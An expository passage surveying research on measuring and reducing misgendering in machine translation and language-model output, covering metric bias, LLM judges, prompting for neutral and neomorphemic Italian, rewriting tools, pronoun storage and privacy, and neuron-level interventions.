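BLEU, a long-established translation score, measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. It penalises a wrong gender ending no more than any other wrong word, and it can penalise a good neutral wording far more. *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) gives several Spanish versions of "Working as a teacher makes me happy". If the neutral *Trabajar como docente me hace feliz* is the reference, the masculine *Trabajar como profesor me hace contento* shares four of its six words with it. The equally neutral *Trabajar como persona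 que enseña me procura mucha alegría* shares only three of nine, so it has less word overlap than the version that assumes the teacher is a man.

COMET and its relatives are neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings, so they can recognise a paraphrase. Some need no reference and score a translation *h* directly against its source *s*. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 scores of this kind, including four language models prompted to give a rating. Where the English left gender open, they compared translations that differed only in gendered words:

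*r* = QE(*s*, feminine version) ÷ QE(*s*, masculine version).

Here QE is the quality score, and an unbiased metric would give *r* = 1. Most metrics gave the masculine version significantly higher scores. In Italian, Spanish and German, all metrics except the MetricX ones and the one using Mistral 7B also scored gendered translations above neutral ones, although neutral wording was the better choice for these sentences. A developer who picks the system with the best score may therefore pick one that makes more gender assumptions.

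Where the English sentence did state a gender, Zaranis and colleagues counted how often a score failed to rank the correct version first, then divided the error rate for women by the rate for men. xCOMET XL was wrong 10% of the time overall, and 1.8 times as often for women as for men. Mistral 7B had a ratio of 1.13, but only because it failed in 74% of cases, so a ratio near 1 can simply mean that a score doesn't respond to gendered endings.

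Developers also use these scores to select training text, so the scores affect more than published rankings. With a typical cut-off, CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine Italian translations in one dataset and 63% of the feminine ones, although professionals produced them all. Zaranis and colleagues tested neutral rewording but not new endings such as the schwa, which are rarer and might score lower.

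A more direct check uses contrasting references, one masculine and one feminine, for the same sentence. A program finds the words that occur in only one of them and looks for these in the output. The number of feminine matches minus the number of masculine ones shows which gender a system favors. But a translation with a synonym or a neutral phrase may match neither list and go unscored. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such methods left at least 20% of the samples in each benchmark unscored. These are the unclear outputs in the invented table, and neutral translations are especially likely to be among them.

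### Language models as judges

An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, can accept wordings that nobody listed in advance. Piergentili and colleagues tested five models as judges of neutral translation, using the professional translations in mGeNTE. In one setting, the judge checked whether a translation contained any masculine or feminine reference to a person. In a harder one, it also checked whether the English source justified the gender.

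GPT-4o classified translations most accurately when the prompt told it to first list every phrase about a person and label each one masculine, feminine or neutral. With that prompt, it classified 90.7% of the Italian translations correctly, 91.8% of the German and 95.1% of the Spanish. When the prompt asked only for a verdict on the sentence, its accuracy on Italian was 75.2%, below the 81.4% of an earlier classifier built for Italian.

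When the judge, GPT-4o, had to consider the source, its accuracy for Italian fell to 77.4%. The errors were concentrated in gendered translations whose English source left gender open. GPT-4o recognised about 90% of these as gendered, but labelled only 52% as wrongly gendered. It accepted a gender that the source didn't support in another 38%, so it would miss many gender assumptions if used on its own.

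Piergentili and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as an evaluator on 1,080 Italian translations by GPT-4, all of which should have been neutral. Human experts had found 740 (69%) fully neutral. GPT-4o recognised 95% of these, but only 80% of the translations it called neutral really were. It would therefore have reported that about 81% of the translations were neutral, instead of 69%. Errors of this kind still need to be corrected for, even though GPT-4o did well in the later check on mGeNTE outputs.

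Human judgement is the standard for all these methods. People largely agree on whether a text misgenders someone; in MisgenderMender, annotators gave the same label 87.4% of the time. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), annotators agreed only moderately on whether a neutral Italian translation was acceptable, and their answers may change as readers get used to such wording. This limits how reliable an automatic judge can be on that question, because it imitates human judgements.

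### When one error covers five words

The definitions of mistakes and assumptions apply in any language, but searching for pronouns isn't reliable in every language. In an Italian sentence without a subject pronoun, the first sign of gender may be an adjective or a participle. In a French text about a man, a word list would flag *elle* even where it agrees with the feminine noun *la victime*. A probability test can't change just one word, because the words that agree with it have to change too. For the dietitian in the French example of the previous section, a fair test would compare three complete sentences, one masculine, one feminine and one inclusive. But it would miss sentences that mix these forms, which make up nearly all the possible combinations.

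Researchers also have to choose whether to count errors by word or by sentence. If 100 such sentences have five gendered words each, a system that gets one word wrong in every sentence and a system that gets all five wrong in 20 sentences both get 20% of the words wrong. But the first misgenders the dietitian in every sentence, and the second in 20% of them. Agreement tends to cluster errors in the same sentence, so the word-level rate alone is a poor measure of how many people a system misgenders. The sentence-level labels of Piergentili and colleagues, however, don't distinguish a translation with one gendered word from one with five.

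In *Reasoning About Gender*, Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) instructed two DeepSeek models to use non-binary forms when translating Italian administrative texts into German. Human annotators labelled one chosen word in each sentence and the sentence as a whole. In about one in seven sentences where the chosen word was non-binary, another word still marked gender. A test that checked only the chosen word would have missed these mixtures.

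Di Natale and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 assign one of four labels, including "incoherent", to each of 544 translations. Each judge disagreed with the human label in 12% of cases. On the roughly two dozen incoherent sentences, however, GPT-4.1 was wrong 91% of the time and GPT-5.1, which reasons before answering, was wrong 78% of the time. One typical error was *die Kandidat:in*, where the noun has an inclusive colon but the article is feminine. The sample is small, but it suggests that current judges are worst at recognising incoherence, a kind of error that tests in English hardly need to cover.

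## Reducing misgendering through instructions and stated preferences

Instructions are the easiest remedy for misgendering to apply, because a developer can add them to a finished product without retraining the model. An instruction can set a general rule, such as avoiding gendered words for people whose gender is unknown, or specify the forms that one person has asked for. Di Natale and colleagues got two DeepSeek models to produce non-binary German by asking for it in the prompt, although some sentences mixed gendered and inclusive forms.

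### Guidelines for 42 languages

In a Microsoft study of meeting summaries, Sitaram and colleagues tested general rules in 42 languages and dialects. They revised a style guide for each language with help from ten native speakers and prepared 20 meeting transcripts per language. GPT-4o summarised the transcripts with and without the guidelines, and people scored the summaries in 27 of the languages.

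The guidelines reduced gender assumptions from 70% of texts to 24%, with no loss of quality. Gender mistakes fell from 26% to 14%, but less evenly. They fell in only 54% of the languages and rose slightly in some, including Spanish and Russian.

A style guide helps less with mistakes than with assumptions. A model can avoid an assumption by leaving gender out, but to avoid a mistake it has to link each person in the transcript to the right forms and keep using them. A rule in favour of neutral wording may add mistakes, because neutral wording counts as a mistake for people with known gendered pronouns. This could explain the rise in Spanish and Russian, but so could chance, because a single summary changes a language's rate by at least five percentage points if each transcript produced one summary.

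The native speakers' average agreement with the guidelines was 4.2, on a scale where higher numbers mean more agreement. Agreement was lower for Hebrew (3.4) and German (3.7), perhaps because Hebrew lacks a settled neutral form and the German gender star is publicly disputed.

Sitaram and colleagues also compared the human scores with those of an LLM judge. They used kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

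κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between people and the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for assumptions and only 0.14 for mistakes. If people and the judge each found a mistake in 20 of 100 texts, they would give the same verdict on 68 texts by chance alone. With a kappa of 0.14, they would agree on about 72, and the judge would flag only about six of the 20 texts that people flagged. A judge that agrees with people this little is a poor substitute for them in the 15 languages without human scores.

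#### Who reviewed the rules

Only 2% of the participants were non-binary, or about eight of the 420 reviewers (ten for each of 42 languages), so more than 30 languages probably had no non-binary reviewer. Random recruitment wouldn't solve this, because if 2% of a population is non-binary, a random group of ten includes no non-binary person 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

Native speakers of any gender can judge whether a sentence is grammatical and clear, but only non-binary speakers can judge whether a form is acceptable to them. If a style guide recommended the masculine plural for a non-binary colleague, ten men and women might all approve of it, and the colleague might still feel misgendered. High ratings are therefore good evidence that readers will tolerate a rule, but weak evidence that it prevents misgendering. To find out whether it does, researchers have to deliberately seek out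 non-binary speakers of each language. They should expect these speakers to disagree, since German alone has at least eleven competing pronoun sets.

#### Does the content of the rules matter?

Some of the effect of guidelines may come from just mentioning gender. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that models write "they" more often and "he" less often when an English prompt mentions gender or resembles a bias test. Comparing a long style guide with no instruction can't separate this effect from the effect of the guide's rules. A third condition, with one general sentence about avoiding gender assumptions, would show how much the detailed rules for each language add.

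### Neutral Italian from three examples

Giving a model examples can help more than describing the task. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* tested Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 on 750 English sentences that leave gender open, using an ordinary request to translate them into Italian. About 3% of the translations were at least partly neutral, mostly because a literal translation happened to contain no gendered word.

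The researchers then gave GPT-4 three example sentences in one of three formats. The simplest showed a gendered and a neutral translation side by side, with "of the writers" translated as *degli scrittori* in the first and *di chi scrive* ("of those who write") in the second. Another first identified the English words that would become gendered in Italian. The last translated the sentence into gendered Italian and then corrected it. With these prompts, roughly 65% to 70% of the translations were fully neutral and another 15% were partly neutral. Results were similar whether or not the words in the examples also occurred in the test sentences, so GPT-4 was doing more than copying the examples.

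Three of the researchers, all native speakers of Italian, judged the translations. They rated over 60% of the neutral wordings from the best prompts as acceptable and 20% to 30% as borderline. For "journalists", GPT-4 wrote *persone che lavorano nel giornalismo* ("people who work in journalism"), then used *persone* again in the same sentence for human rights activists. Two raters found the repetition awkward. The third rejected the translation, partly because not everyone who works in journalism is a journalist.

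Every sentence in this test needed a neutral translation, so the test did not measure whether GPT-4 could identify when neutrality was appropriate. mGeNTE later added that task, and the models it evaluated often failed to produce neutral Italian even with examples and guidelines in the prompt.

### Teaching a model new endings

Neutral wording doesn't satisfy someone who has asked for the schwa or the asterisk. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, tested whether a prompt can teach such endings to a model. Their dataset, Neo-GATE, has 841 English test sentences that leave gender open. The Italian translations contain placeholders wherever a word would show gender, and a program replaces these with the forms of any chosen system. These are the four affected words in "The department chair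 said they might hire new professors":

| Version | the | chair | new | professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | il | direttore | nuovi | professori |
| Feminine | la | direttrice | nuove | professoresse |
| Placeholders | (article) | direttor(singular) | nuov(plural) | professor(plural) |
| Asterisk | l\* | direttor\* | nuov\* | professor\* |
| Schwa | lə | direttorə | nuovɜ | professorɜ |

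Nouns and adjectives keep their stem, and the placeholder covers only the ending. Articles and other small words get a placeholder for the whole word, because *il* and *la* have no common stem and supporters of new forms disagree about what should replace them. If a new system of forms appears, researchers only have to write a new list of replacements.

To score a translation, a program looks for each of the 2,479 marked words in its masculine, feminine or new form. It then calculates four numbers:

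- coverage = marked words found in any of the three forms ÷ all marked words
- accuracy = marked words in the new form ÷ marked words found
- coverage-weighted accuracy = coverage × accuracy = marked words in the new form ÷ all marked words
- mis-generation = other words with a new ending ÷ all marked words

Suppose a system translates the sentence about the department chair with *l\* coordinator\**, *nuov\** and *professori*. The scoring program finds three of the four marked words, two of them in the new form. Coverage is 75%, accuracy 67% and coverage-weighted accuracy 50%. *Coordinator\** is a reasonable word for the chair and has the right ending, but it isn't on the list, so it counts as a mis-generation. Some of the errors counted in this score are therefore acceptable synonyms.

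#### The effect of examples

Piergentili and colleagues tested four models with no examples and with one, four or eight. A direct example went straight from English to Italian with new endings. Other examples put a masculine translation first, or a masculine and a feminine one, so that the model could see which parts of the sentence should change. These are some of the results:

| Model and sign | Examples in the prompt | Coverage-weighted accuracy (%) | Mis-generation (%) |
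|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asterisk | none | 42.6 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4, asterisk | 8, direct | 48.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4, asterisk | 8, masculine first | 55.9 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4, schwa | none | 28.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4, schwa | 8, direct | 43.0 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4, schwa | 8, masculine first | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| Mixtral, asterisk | none | 13.4 | 52.2 |
| Mixtral, asterisk | 4, masculine and feminine first | 49.0 | 84.3 |

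Examples doubled GPT-4's score for the schwa. The prompt with eight examples and a masculine translation first produced the most correct forms, but about 44% of the words GPT-4 wrote with a schwa were not among the marked words and so had it wrongly. With direct examples, the figure was 37%. Someone who never wants to read *il* or *la* about themselves might prefer the first prompt, while an office that needs readable letters might choose the second.

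Mixtral often added the gender-neutral ending to words that don't refer to people. It translated "They asked everyone to remain silent" with *rimanerə in silenziə*, putting a schwa on both "remain" and "silence". GPT-4's score for the asterisk fell from 42.6% to 3.6% when the prompt included a single example showing the masculine, feminine and asterisk versions.

The other two models, Llama 2 and Tower, hardly improved. Tower, a model specialised in translation, wrote no new endings without examples. The text its developers used to specialise it contained almost none of the characters used in those endings.

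### Newer results for Italian

*GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) made Neo-GATE part of a shared test for Italian models with three tasks: finding gendered expressions, rewriting them, and translating from English without adding gender. The test used Neo-GATE for the schwa, the same parliamentary sentences as the GPT-4 study for neutral wording, and administrative texts from the University of Brescia. It also simplified the schwa system by using ə for both singular and plural.

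*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) has results for four models. These are the coverage-weighted accuracies with the schwa:

| Model | Rewriting Italian | Translating from English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 58% |
| Anita 8B | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 42% |
| Minerva 7B | 45% | 28% |

Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, translated about as well as GPT-4 had with its best prompt, though the simpler schwa system makes the comparison inexact. Rewriting was easier for all four models, probably because they only had to change some of the words in an existing Italian sentence.

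The researchers also checked by hand 50 of Llama 3.1 70B's outputs for each task and dataset. When it rewrote Neo-GATE sentences, 64% of the outputs replaced the gender markers with new endings, but 29% had a schwa on a word that didn't need one. *Paziente* ("patient"), for example, is the same for men and women, but the model turned it into *pazientə*. In 28% of the outputs, a word needed a schwa but had the wrong form, such as *delə* instead of *dellə* ("of the").

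The score of 56% for neutral translation is only slightly better than the score of about 50% that a system would get by always writing gendered Italian, since half of the English sentences need a gendered translation. In the sample checked by hand, only 6% of the translations were inclusive and 82% were gendered. All four models are much weaker than the best chatbots of late 2026.

The Neo-GATE and *GFG* prompts both instruct the model to use the schwa in all words that refer to human beings. But a real text may mention one person who wants the schwa and another who wants feminine forms. Frenda and colleagues acknowledge that their English–Italian datasets contain no texts in which only one of several people needs rewriting. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can use the schwa for one person without misgendering another.

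### What a system needs to store

Software needs a record of which forms each person uses. In English, a short list of pronouns is usually enough. For Italian, the simplified schwa system of Frenda and colleagues has 29 entries, including articles, possessives, object pronouns, and combinations of preposition and article such as *dellə*. Software needs all of these forms, not just the label "schwa", but a developer can store them once and let users select the system instead of filling in every entry.

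For Camille, the non-binary nurse, a useful record might look like this:

| What to store | Camille's choice |
|---|---|
| Pronoun in French | *iel* |
| Endings in French | raised dot, as in *content·e* |
| Job title | "on the nursing staff" rather than a coined noun |
| Form of address | first name and surname, no title |
| Pronoun in English | "they" |
| If a form isn't available | reword, never masculine |
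| Where this applies | at work, but not in letters to the family home |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. Without a stated fallback, software that can't produce *content·e* may revert to *content*. It may also use Camille's work pronoun in front of relatives if the context for each pronoun isn't specified.

Frenda and colleagues point out that the schwa can make reading harder for people with dyslexia or impaired vision, and that screen readers differ in which new endings they read correctly. They suggest letting each user choose the sign that works best for them. This is easy when the text addresses that user. But when a blind colleague reads a text about Camille, replacing Camille's dot with another sign may help the colleague but departs from what Camille asked for. Rewording the sentence may suit both of them better.

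### What current products offer

Apple's *TermOfAddress* lets developers of iPhone and Mac apps choose masculine, feminine or neutral forms for a person, or define new pronouns for a particular language. Apple's example defines *xey*, *xem*, *xeir*, *xeirs* and *xemself*, so that "They liked your post" becomes "Xey liked your post". A custom entry contains only a language and its pronouns, so a French entry could include the pronoun *iel* but could not specify adjective endings, such as the one in *content·e*.

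According to comments in Apple's source code, viewable on Searchfox, the neutral option uses neutral pronouns and "epicene" verbs and adjectives, which have the same form for all genders. French *jeune* ("young") is epicene, but masculine *content* and feminine *contente* ("happy") have no third form in standard spelling. Apple notes that some terms of address don't exist in every language.

Sample code from Apple's *Unlock the power of grammatical agreement* (2023) stores several terms of address for a person and uses the first one that fits the app's language. This lets someone use "xey" in English and feminine forms in Spanish, but if they want to alternate between two sets of terms in the same language, the app would always use the first.

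Android's grammatical gender tool covers only the person using the app. Google's *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender* lists feminine, masculine and neuter as the options. A French app can show a woman *Vous êtes abonnée* ("You are subscribed"), a man *Vous êtes abonné*, and everyone else *Abonnement activé* ("Subscription enabled"). If the version for a user's gender is missing, the app shows its default text, which is the neutral sentence in Google's example. If a developer made the masculine version the default instead, the app would misgender users who had chosen neuter wherever the neuter text was missing.

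Other features are more limited. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds pronoun fields with privacy focus to Contacts app* (2024) describes a field for pronouns, which users previously typed into a contact's notes as a workaround. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* explains that users of its Translate app can choose the grammatical gender of people in translations from English into Spanish, French or Portuguese. The article's example offers only the feminine *enfermera* and the masculine *enfermero* for "nurse".

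These tools mostly fill in sentences that developers wrote in advance, so they can follow a stored choice reliably. A chatbot writes new sentences and may not follow the choice. The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* found that nearly all the tested models tended to replace a given neopronoun with "he" or "she". Claude 3 and GPT-4 sometimes used "they" instead.

### Privacy and outing

A stored pronoun can out someone, so developers have to control who can read it. On Android, only privileged preinstalled apps with a special permission can read the system-wide gender setting, according to Google's *GrammaticalInflectionManager*. Android stores the setting in an encrypted file, according to a comment in Android code hosted by the e Foundation. Ordinary apps have to ask their users separately. This is less convenient and can leave copies of the answer with many companies, but it lets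 a person give different answers to a bank and a dating app.

Encrypting a stored pronoun doesn't keep it private if the software reveals it in what it writes. Suppose Camille's employer stores *iel* as Camille's pronoun for internal messages, and an AI assistant then uses it in minutes for a client. The client now knows that Camille uses *iel*, which Camille may have told only colleagues. The assistant used the correct pronoun, but in a setting the preference didn't cover. In a country where being openly non-binary is dangerous, this disclosure could put Camille at risk.

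Developers can reduce this risk by asking people where to use each form and showing them a sample sentence before anyone else sees it. They should also let people change or delete their choice, including in older records that other software still reads.

### Asking, neutral wording or following the user

Software without a stored preference can ask for one, choose neutral wording, or use the forms people use for themselves. None of the studies above compared all three.

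Asking people which forms they prefer gives the best information when they are present and willing to answer. It can also reliably discover a preference for a form they haven't used. But a compulsory question may force someone to choose between outing themselves and giving a false answer. Making the question optional and asking about wording helps, for example by showing *Bienvenido*, *Bienvenida* and *Te damos la bienvenida* ("We welcome you") as possible greetings in Spanish. Asking before every reply would be tiresome, and a user often can't answer for somebody else.

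Neutral wording requires no personal data and works before users have answered any questions. It also helps people other than non-binary users. Suppose a Spanish app has 500 men, 490 women and 10 non-binary people among its users, and the non-binary users accept only neutral forms. The masculine *Bienvenido* would misgender all the women and non-binary users, 500 people in total, whereas *Te damos la bienvenida* would misgender no one. Google objects that neutral phrasing can change the tone of a message. Neutral wording is also less suitable once someone has asked for gendered forms.

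A chatbot can follow the gendered forms users choose for themselves instead of asking which they prefer. If someone writes *sono stanca* ("I am tired") to an Italian chatbot, feminine endings are a reasonable choice for the reply. The chatbot can also adjust if the user switches forms during a conversation, which a fixed setting can't do. That might suit Hindi-speaking hijras who mix masculine and feminine forms, although a chatbot that copied the mixture mechanically could get the meaning of the mixture wrong.

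However, the gendered forms in a user's text can mislead a chatbot about how to address that user. Someone may write *sono stanca* ("I am tired", feminine) as a line for a character in a story. The Croatian speakers whom Šincek interviewed often used the forms for their sex assigned at birth, and a person who does this may still prefer neutral wording from others. When a French speaker dictates "I am tired", speech recognition software has to guess between *fatigué* and *fatiguée*, which sound the same, and a chatbot that follows the resulting text is relying on that guess.

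Software can sensibly follow a stated preference where one applies, then clear evidence from the user's own wording, and use neutral language if it has neither. It can ask the user when neutral wording would be misleading or very awkward. Lauscher and colleagues recommended a similar approach for translation.

The order works less well for people other than the user. If a manager dictates a report that calls Camille *il*, that wording is evidence of the manager's habits, not of Camille's preferences. An assistant that is permitted to use Camille's stored forms in that report can suggest *iel*. But if Camille has shared those forms only with certain colleagues, even the suggestion could out Camille to the manager, so a neutral rewording is safer.

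## Reducing misgendering by changing training data and models

A neutral rewording of a report about Camille has to change every word that shows Camille's gender and leave the other words alone. A chatbot can try to do this when prompted, but developers can also train a program specifically for the task. *GeNRe* (2025) defines this task, gender rewriting, as producing alternative sentences that neutralise gender, use inclusive forms or switch to another gender. Developers can run the program on finished text, such as a machine translation, or on a model's training data.

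### Rewriting text

English needs few changes. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, and Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, wrote rules that replace "he" and "she" with "they". The rules also have to change some verbs ("she knows" becomes "they know") and decide whether "her" should become "their" or "them". Both groups ran their rules on ordinary text and trained a neural network on the resulting pairs of sentences. They measured the results by word error rate:

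word error rate = (wrong + missing + extra words) ÷ words in the correct version.

Both networks had error rates below 1%.

German is harder because rules have to find every article, noun and adjective that refers to a person. *Leiter*, for example, can mean "leader" or "ladder", and only the leader needs a gender star. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, avoided most of these rules by starting from text that was already inclusive:

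1. They collected German sentences from the web with inclusive forms, such as *mit einem\*r Schüler\*in* ("with a student").
2. They used a translation system to turn each sentence into English and back into German. English "student" has no gender, so the German usually came back as the masculine *mit einem Schüler*. In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90% of the inclusive forms became masculine.
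3. They copied the masculine words into the original sentence, so that the two versions differed as little as possible otherwise.
4. They trained a network on 8.8 million such pairs to turn the masculine version back into the original.

The network thus learns to produce sentences that people wrote, and most translation errors affect only its input. The collected sentences were mostly plural, so the researchers used a language model to write more singular ones. They also added feminine versions of the input. The table compares the finished rewriter with an earlier program built on rules, using news sentences that contain gendered words:

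| Version | Word error rate, all | Plural forms | Singular forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 20.6% | 16.0% | 24.1% |
| Rules | 15.0% | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Trained rewriter | 13.2% | 4.7% | 19.7% |

The rewriter handles plurals well, so it suits texts about groups. A text about one non-binary person mostly needs singular forms, and the error rate for those fell by less than a fifth.

Amrhein and colleagues also asked 294 volunteers, 82 of them non-binary, to rate how gender-fair paragraphs were on a scale from 1 to 5. The original paragraphs averaged 1.79, the rewriter's versions 2.93 and human rewrites 3.98. About 68% of the volunteers disagreed that they would rather read an error-free text without gender-fair wording than one with mistakes in that wording. The volunteers came from groups that oppose gender discrimination, so they don't represent German readers in general, but they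 are the people most likely to want such a tool. The averages combine participants of all genders, and a reader can find a paragraph gender-fair and still dislike being referred to with the gender star.

The rewriter also replaces *sie* ("she") when it refers to a particular woman. Amrhein and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the input may already misgender someone, for instance if it was translated from a language without gendered pronouns. This is a reasonable default for machine translation, but it would misgender a person who has asked for *sie*.

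#### Portuguese and Italian

For Portuguese, Veloso, Coheur and Ribeiro (2023), in *A Rewriting Approach for Gender Inclusivity in Portuguese*, went back to rules. They had no large collection of inclusive text, and the examples they found were often inconsistent. In *minha amigue* ("my friend"), for instance, the first word is feminine and the second neutral. Their program looks for words that refer to people, then changes those words and the ones that agree with them, using the pronoun *elu* and usually the ending *-e*. Under its rules, "Sérgio is Mariana's friend" changes as follows:

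| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| *O Sérgio é o amigo da Mariana.* | *Sérgio é ê amigue de Mariana.* |

The articles before both names disappear, and "the friend" gets a new article and ending. Agreement causes many of the mistakes. For example, *Bom dia, senhora* ("Good morning, madam") became *Boe dia, senhore*, although "good" agrees with "day", not with the woman's gender.

Veloso and colleagues then used the rules to create 25,000 pairs of sentences and trained an existing translation model on most of them. This model left *bom dia* unchanged in a similar greeting, but it made other errors, such as *Elu está parado na parte mais frie do complexo* ("They are standing in the coldest part of the complex"), where *parado*, which describes the person, has a masculine ending and *frie*, which describes the part of the building, has a neutral one. On 500 hand-corrected sentences, the average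 word error rate was 18.6% without rewriting, 6.6% with the rules and 7.5% with the trained model.

A small dataset carefully written by hand can also be enough to train a model. Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025), in *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, collected 2,278 gendered Italian sentences and rewrote them by hand with the schwa. They trained small models on these pairs and prompted larger ones with up to 32 examples. On Neo-GATE, the best trained model (220 million parameters) scored 67% for coverage-weighted accuracy, while the best prompted model, Ministral (8 billion parameters), scored 31%. The trained model also put fewer new endings on the wrong words.

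A larger model can make up for some of the missing training. Llama 3.1 70B reached 73% on a similar task with only a prompt. The models in Mainardi and colleagues' study often rewrote only part of a phrase, as in *lə miə amicə tedesca* ("my German friend"), where *tedesca* ("German") is still feminine. Each of their training sentences also treats everyone it mentions the same way, so the models had no examples of changing the forms for one person and keeping them for another.

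### Does a neutral form create a third category?

Dev and colleagues warn that adding artificial examples to training data can misrepresent non-binary genders as a single gender. A program that changes every "he" and "she" to "they", for example, gives the wrong pronoun to people who use "xe" and to non-binary people who use "she". Artificial examples also contain little about non-binary people's lives. If a program replaces "he" with "they" in a male footballer's biography, the text is still about that man's career and family. Dev and colleagues are also concerned about examples that ignore how gender combines with other parts of a person's identity.

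Katta Spiel, a researcher at TU Wien, took the criticism further in a keynote at the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*. Spiel sees a basic mismatch between rigid machines and a concept that keeps changing, and questions whether collecting or synthesising more data can resolve it.

In partial reply, Veloso and colleagues say they aren't claiming that *elu* is better than *ile* or any other Portuguese pronoun, and that they hope to support more of them. Amrhein and colleagues acknowledge that German has many acceptable forms but argue that offering one of them, even with mistakes, is better than offering none.

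The strength of the objection depends on why the software uses a neutral form. If nobody knows an engineer's gender, "they" leaves it open without assigning a third gender. The objection is much stronger when software writes "they" or *elu* because it has labelled somebody non-binary. That person needs the forms they have asked for, and a third label can't supply them. Developers could train a rewriter on several sets of forms and specify which one to use for each person, much as Neo-GATE's placeholders let researchers switch between endings. They would still have to add new forms as people adopt them, which is the difficulty Spiel describes.

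### Training on text with other pronouns

Developers can also improve a model's handling of neutral pronouns by adding them to its training text. Umeå University describes how the researcher Hannah Devinney changed *han är student* ("he is a student") to *hen är student*. This method is usually called counterfactual data augmentation. Its advantage is that any labels on the original sentence still apply. For example, if annotators have marked *han* as a pronoun referring to a particular person, the same label is right for *hen*.

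van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024), in *Transforming Dutch*, summarise a Swedish study by Björklund and Devinney (2023) that used this method for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb, a pronoun and so on. Putting *hen* in just 2% of the training sentences was enough to close the gap between *hen* and the gendered pronouns.

Van Boven and colleagues applied the method to Dutch coreference resolution, in which a program links each pronoun to the person it refers to. They tested the neutral pronouns *hen* and *die*. *Hen* won a 2016 vote on neutral pronouns held by a Dutch transgender organisation, in which 500 community members took part. Both words already had other uses, *hen* as the plural "them" and *die* as "that" or "who". The million-word collection that the researchers used contains *hen* 290 times and *die* 7,282 times, but never as a singular pronoun for a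 person. Of its third-person pronouns, 79.1% are masculine.

The researchers made versions of the text with different pronouns, hid people's names and replaced gendered nouns. One sentence changed like this:

| Version | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *Na zijn herstel vindt hij zijn vrouw en zijn moeder terug in Folkestone.* | After his recovery he finds his wife and his mother in Folkestone. |
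| With *hen* | *Na hun herstel vindt hen hun persoon en hun ouder terug in Folkestone.* | After their recovery they find their person and their parent in Folkestone. |

"Parent" is a good replacement for "mother", but "person" is wrong for "wife", an error that arose because *vrouw* means both "wife" and "woman". Only 17 of the 1,111 replacements the researchers checked were wrong.

Before the extra training, the system did worse on *hen* and *die* than on the gendered pronouns. Training on the altered text substantially reduced the gap, even with a handful of documents. It also improved results for neopronouns the system had never seen. Delexicalisation, which replaces the specific pronoun with a general label during training, didn't help.

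The transfer to unseen neopronouns is the most useful of these results, because giving "xe" its own tokens, as Ovalle and colleagues did, helps only with pronouns that developers list in advance. But coreference resolution tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person, and a model that links a new pronoun to Noa may still call Noa "she" when it generates text.

Extra training can also make a model worse at other pronouns, as it did in Ovalle and colleagues' experiments with "xe". Developers therefore need to test every set of pronouns, including the common ones, before and after the training.

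Swedish and Dutch suit this method because their verbs and most of their adjectives don't show a person's gender. In Portuguese or Polish, a program that swaps only pronouns would produce ungrammatical training text. Developers would need a rewriter that also changes the endings, and a model can learn the rewriter's mistakes. Portuguese *gentil* ("kind") is the same for men and women, but Veloso and colleagues' rules changed it to *gentile*, and the model they trained on the rules' output also wrote *gentile*.

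### Switching off neurons in English models

A third method leaves the training text alone and changes what happens inside the model as it writes. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, small units that produce a number, called an activation, for every token. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or neutral English. They ran labelled sentences of all three kinds through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and compared each neuron's activations for one category *g* with those for the other two, using three measures:

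- effect size: *d* = (μ_g − μ_other) ÷ √((σ²_g + σ²_other) ÷ 2)
- difference in log-odds: Δ = log(p_g ÷ (1 − p_g)) − log(p_other ÷ (1 − p_other))
- relative difference: *r* = (μ_g − μ_other) ÷ (|μ_other| + ε)

Here μ is the average activation, σ² its variance and *p* the share of tokens for which the activation is positive. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron averages 0.6 on neutral sentences and 0.2 on the others, with a variance of 0.16 in both groups. Its effect size is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. If its activation is positive for 60% of the tokens in neutral sentences and 30% of the tokens in the others, Δ is about 1.25, and *r* is about 2.

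The researchers put the three measures on a common scale and combined them into one score per category. A neuron counts as neutral if its neutral score is higher than its other two category scores and it passes minimum values, including 0.5 for *d* and 0.7 for Δ. Most of the neurons they found in Qwen were in the first six layers, while those in Llama were more spread out.

You and colleagues then asked each model to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. For a neutral rewrite, they switched off the feminine and masculine neurons and left the neutral ones on. They compared the results with the same request without any masking, counting words from three lists. The table shows the percentage of words that belonged to the requested category, before and after masking, on two sets of test sentences:

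| Model and test set | Feminine requested | Masculine requested | Neutral requested |
|---|---|---|---|
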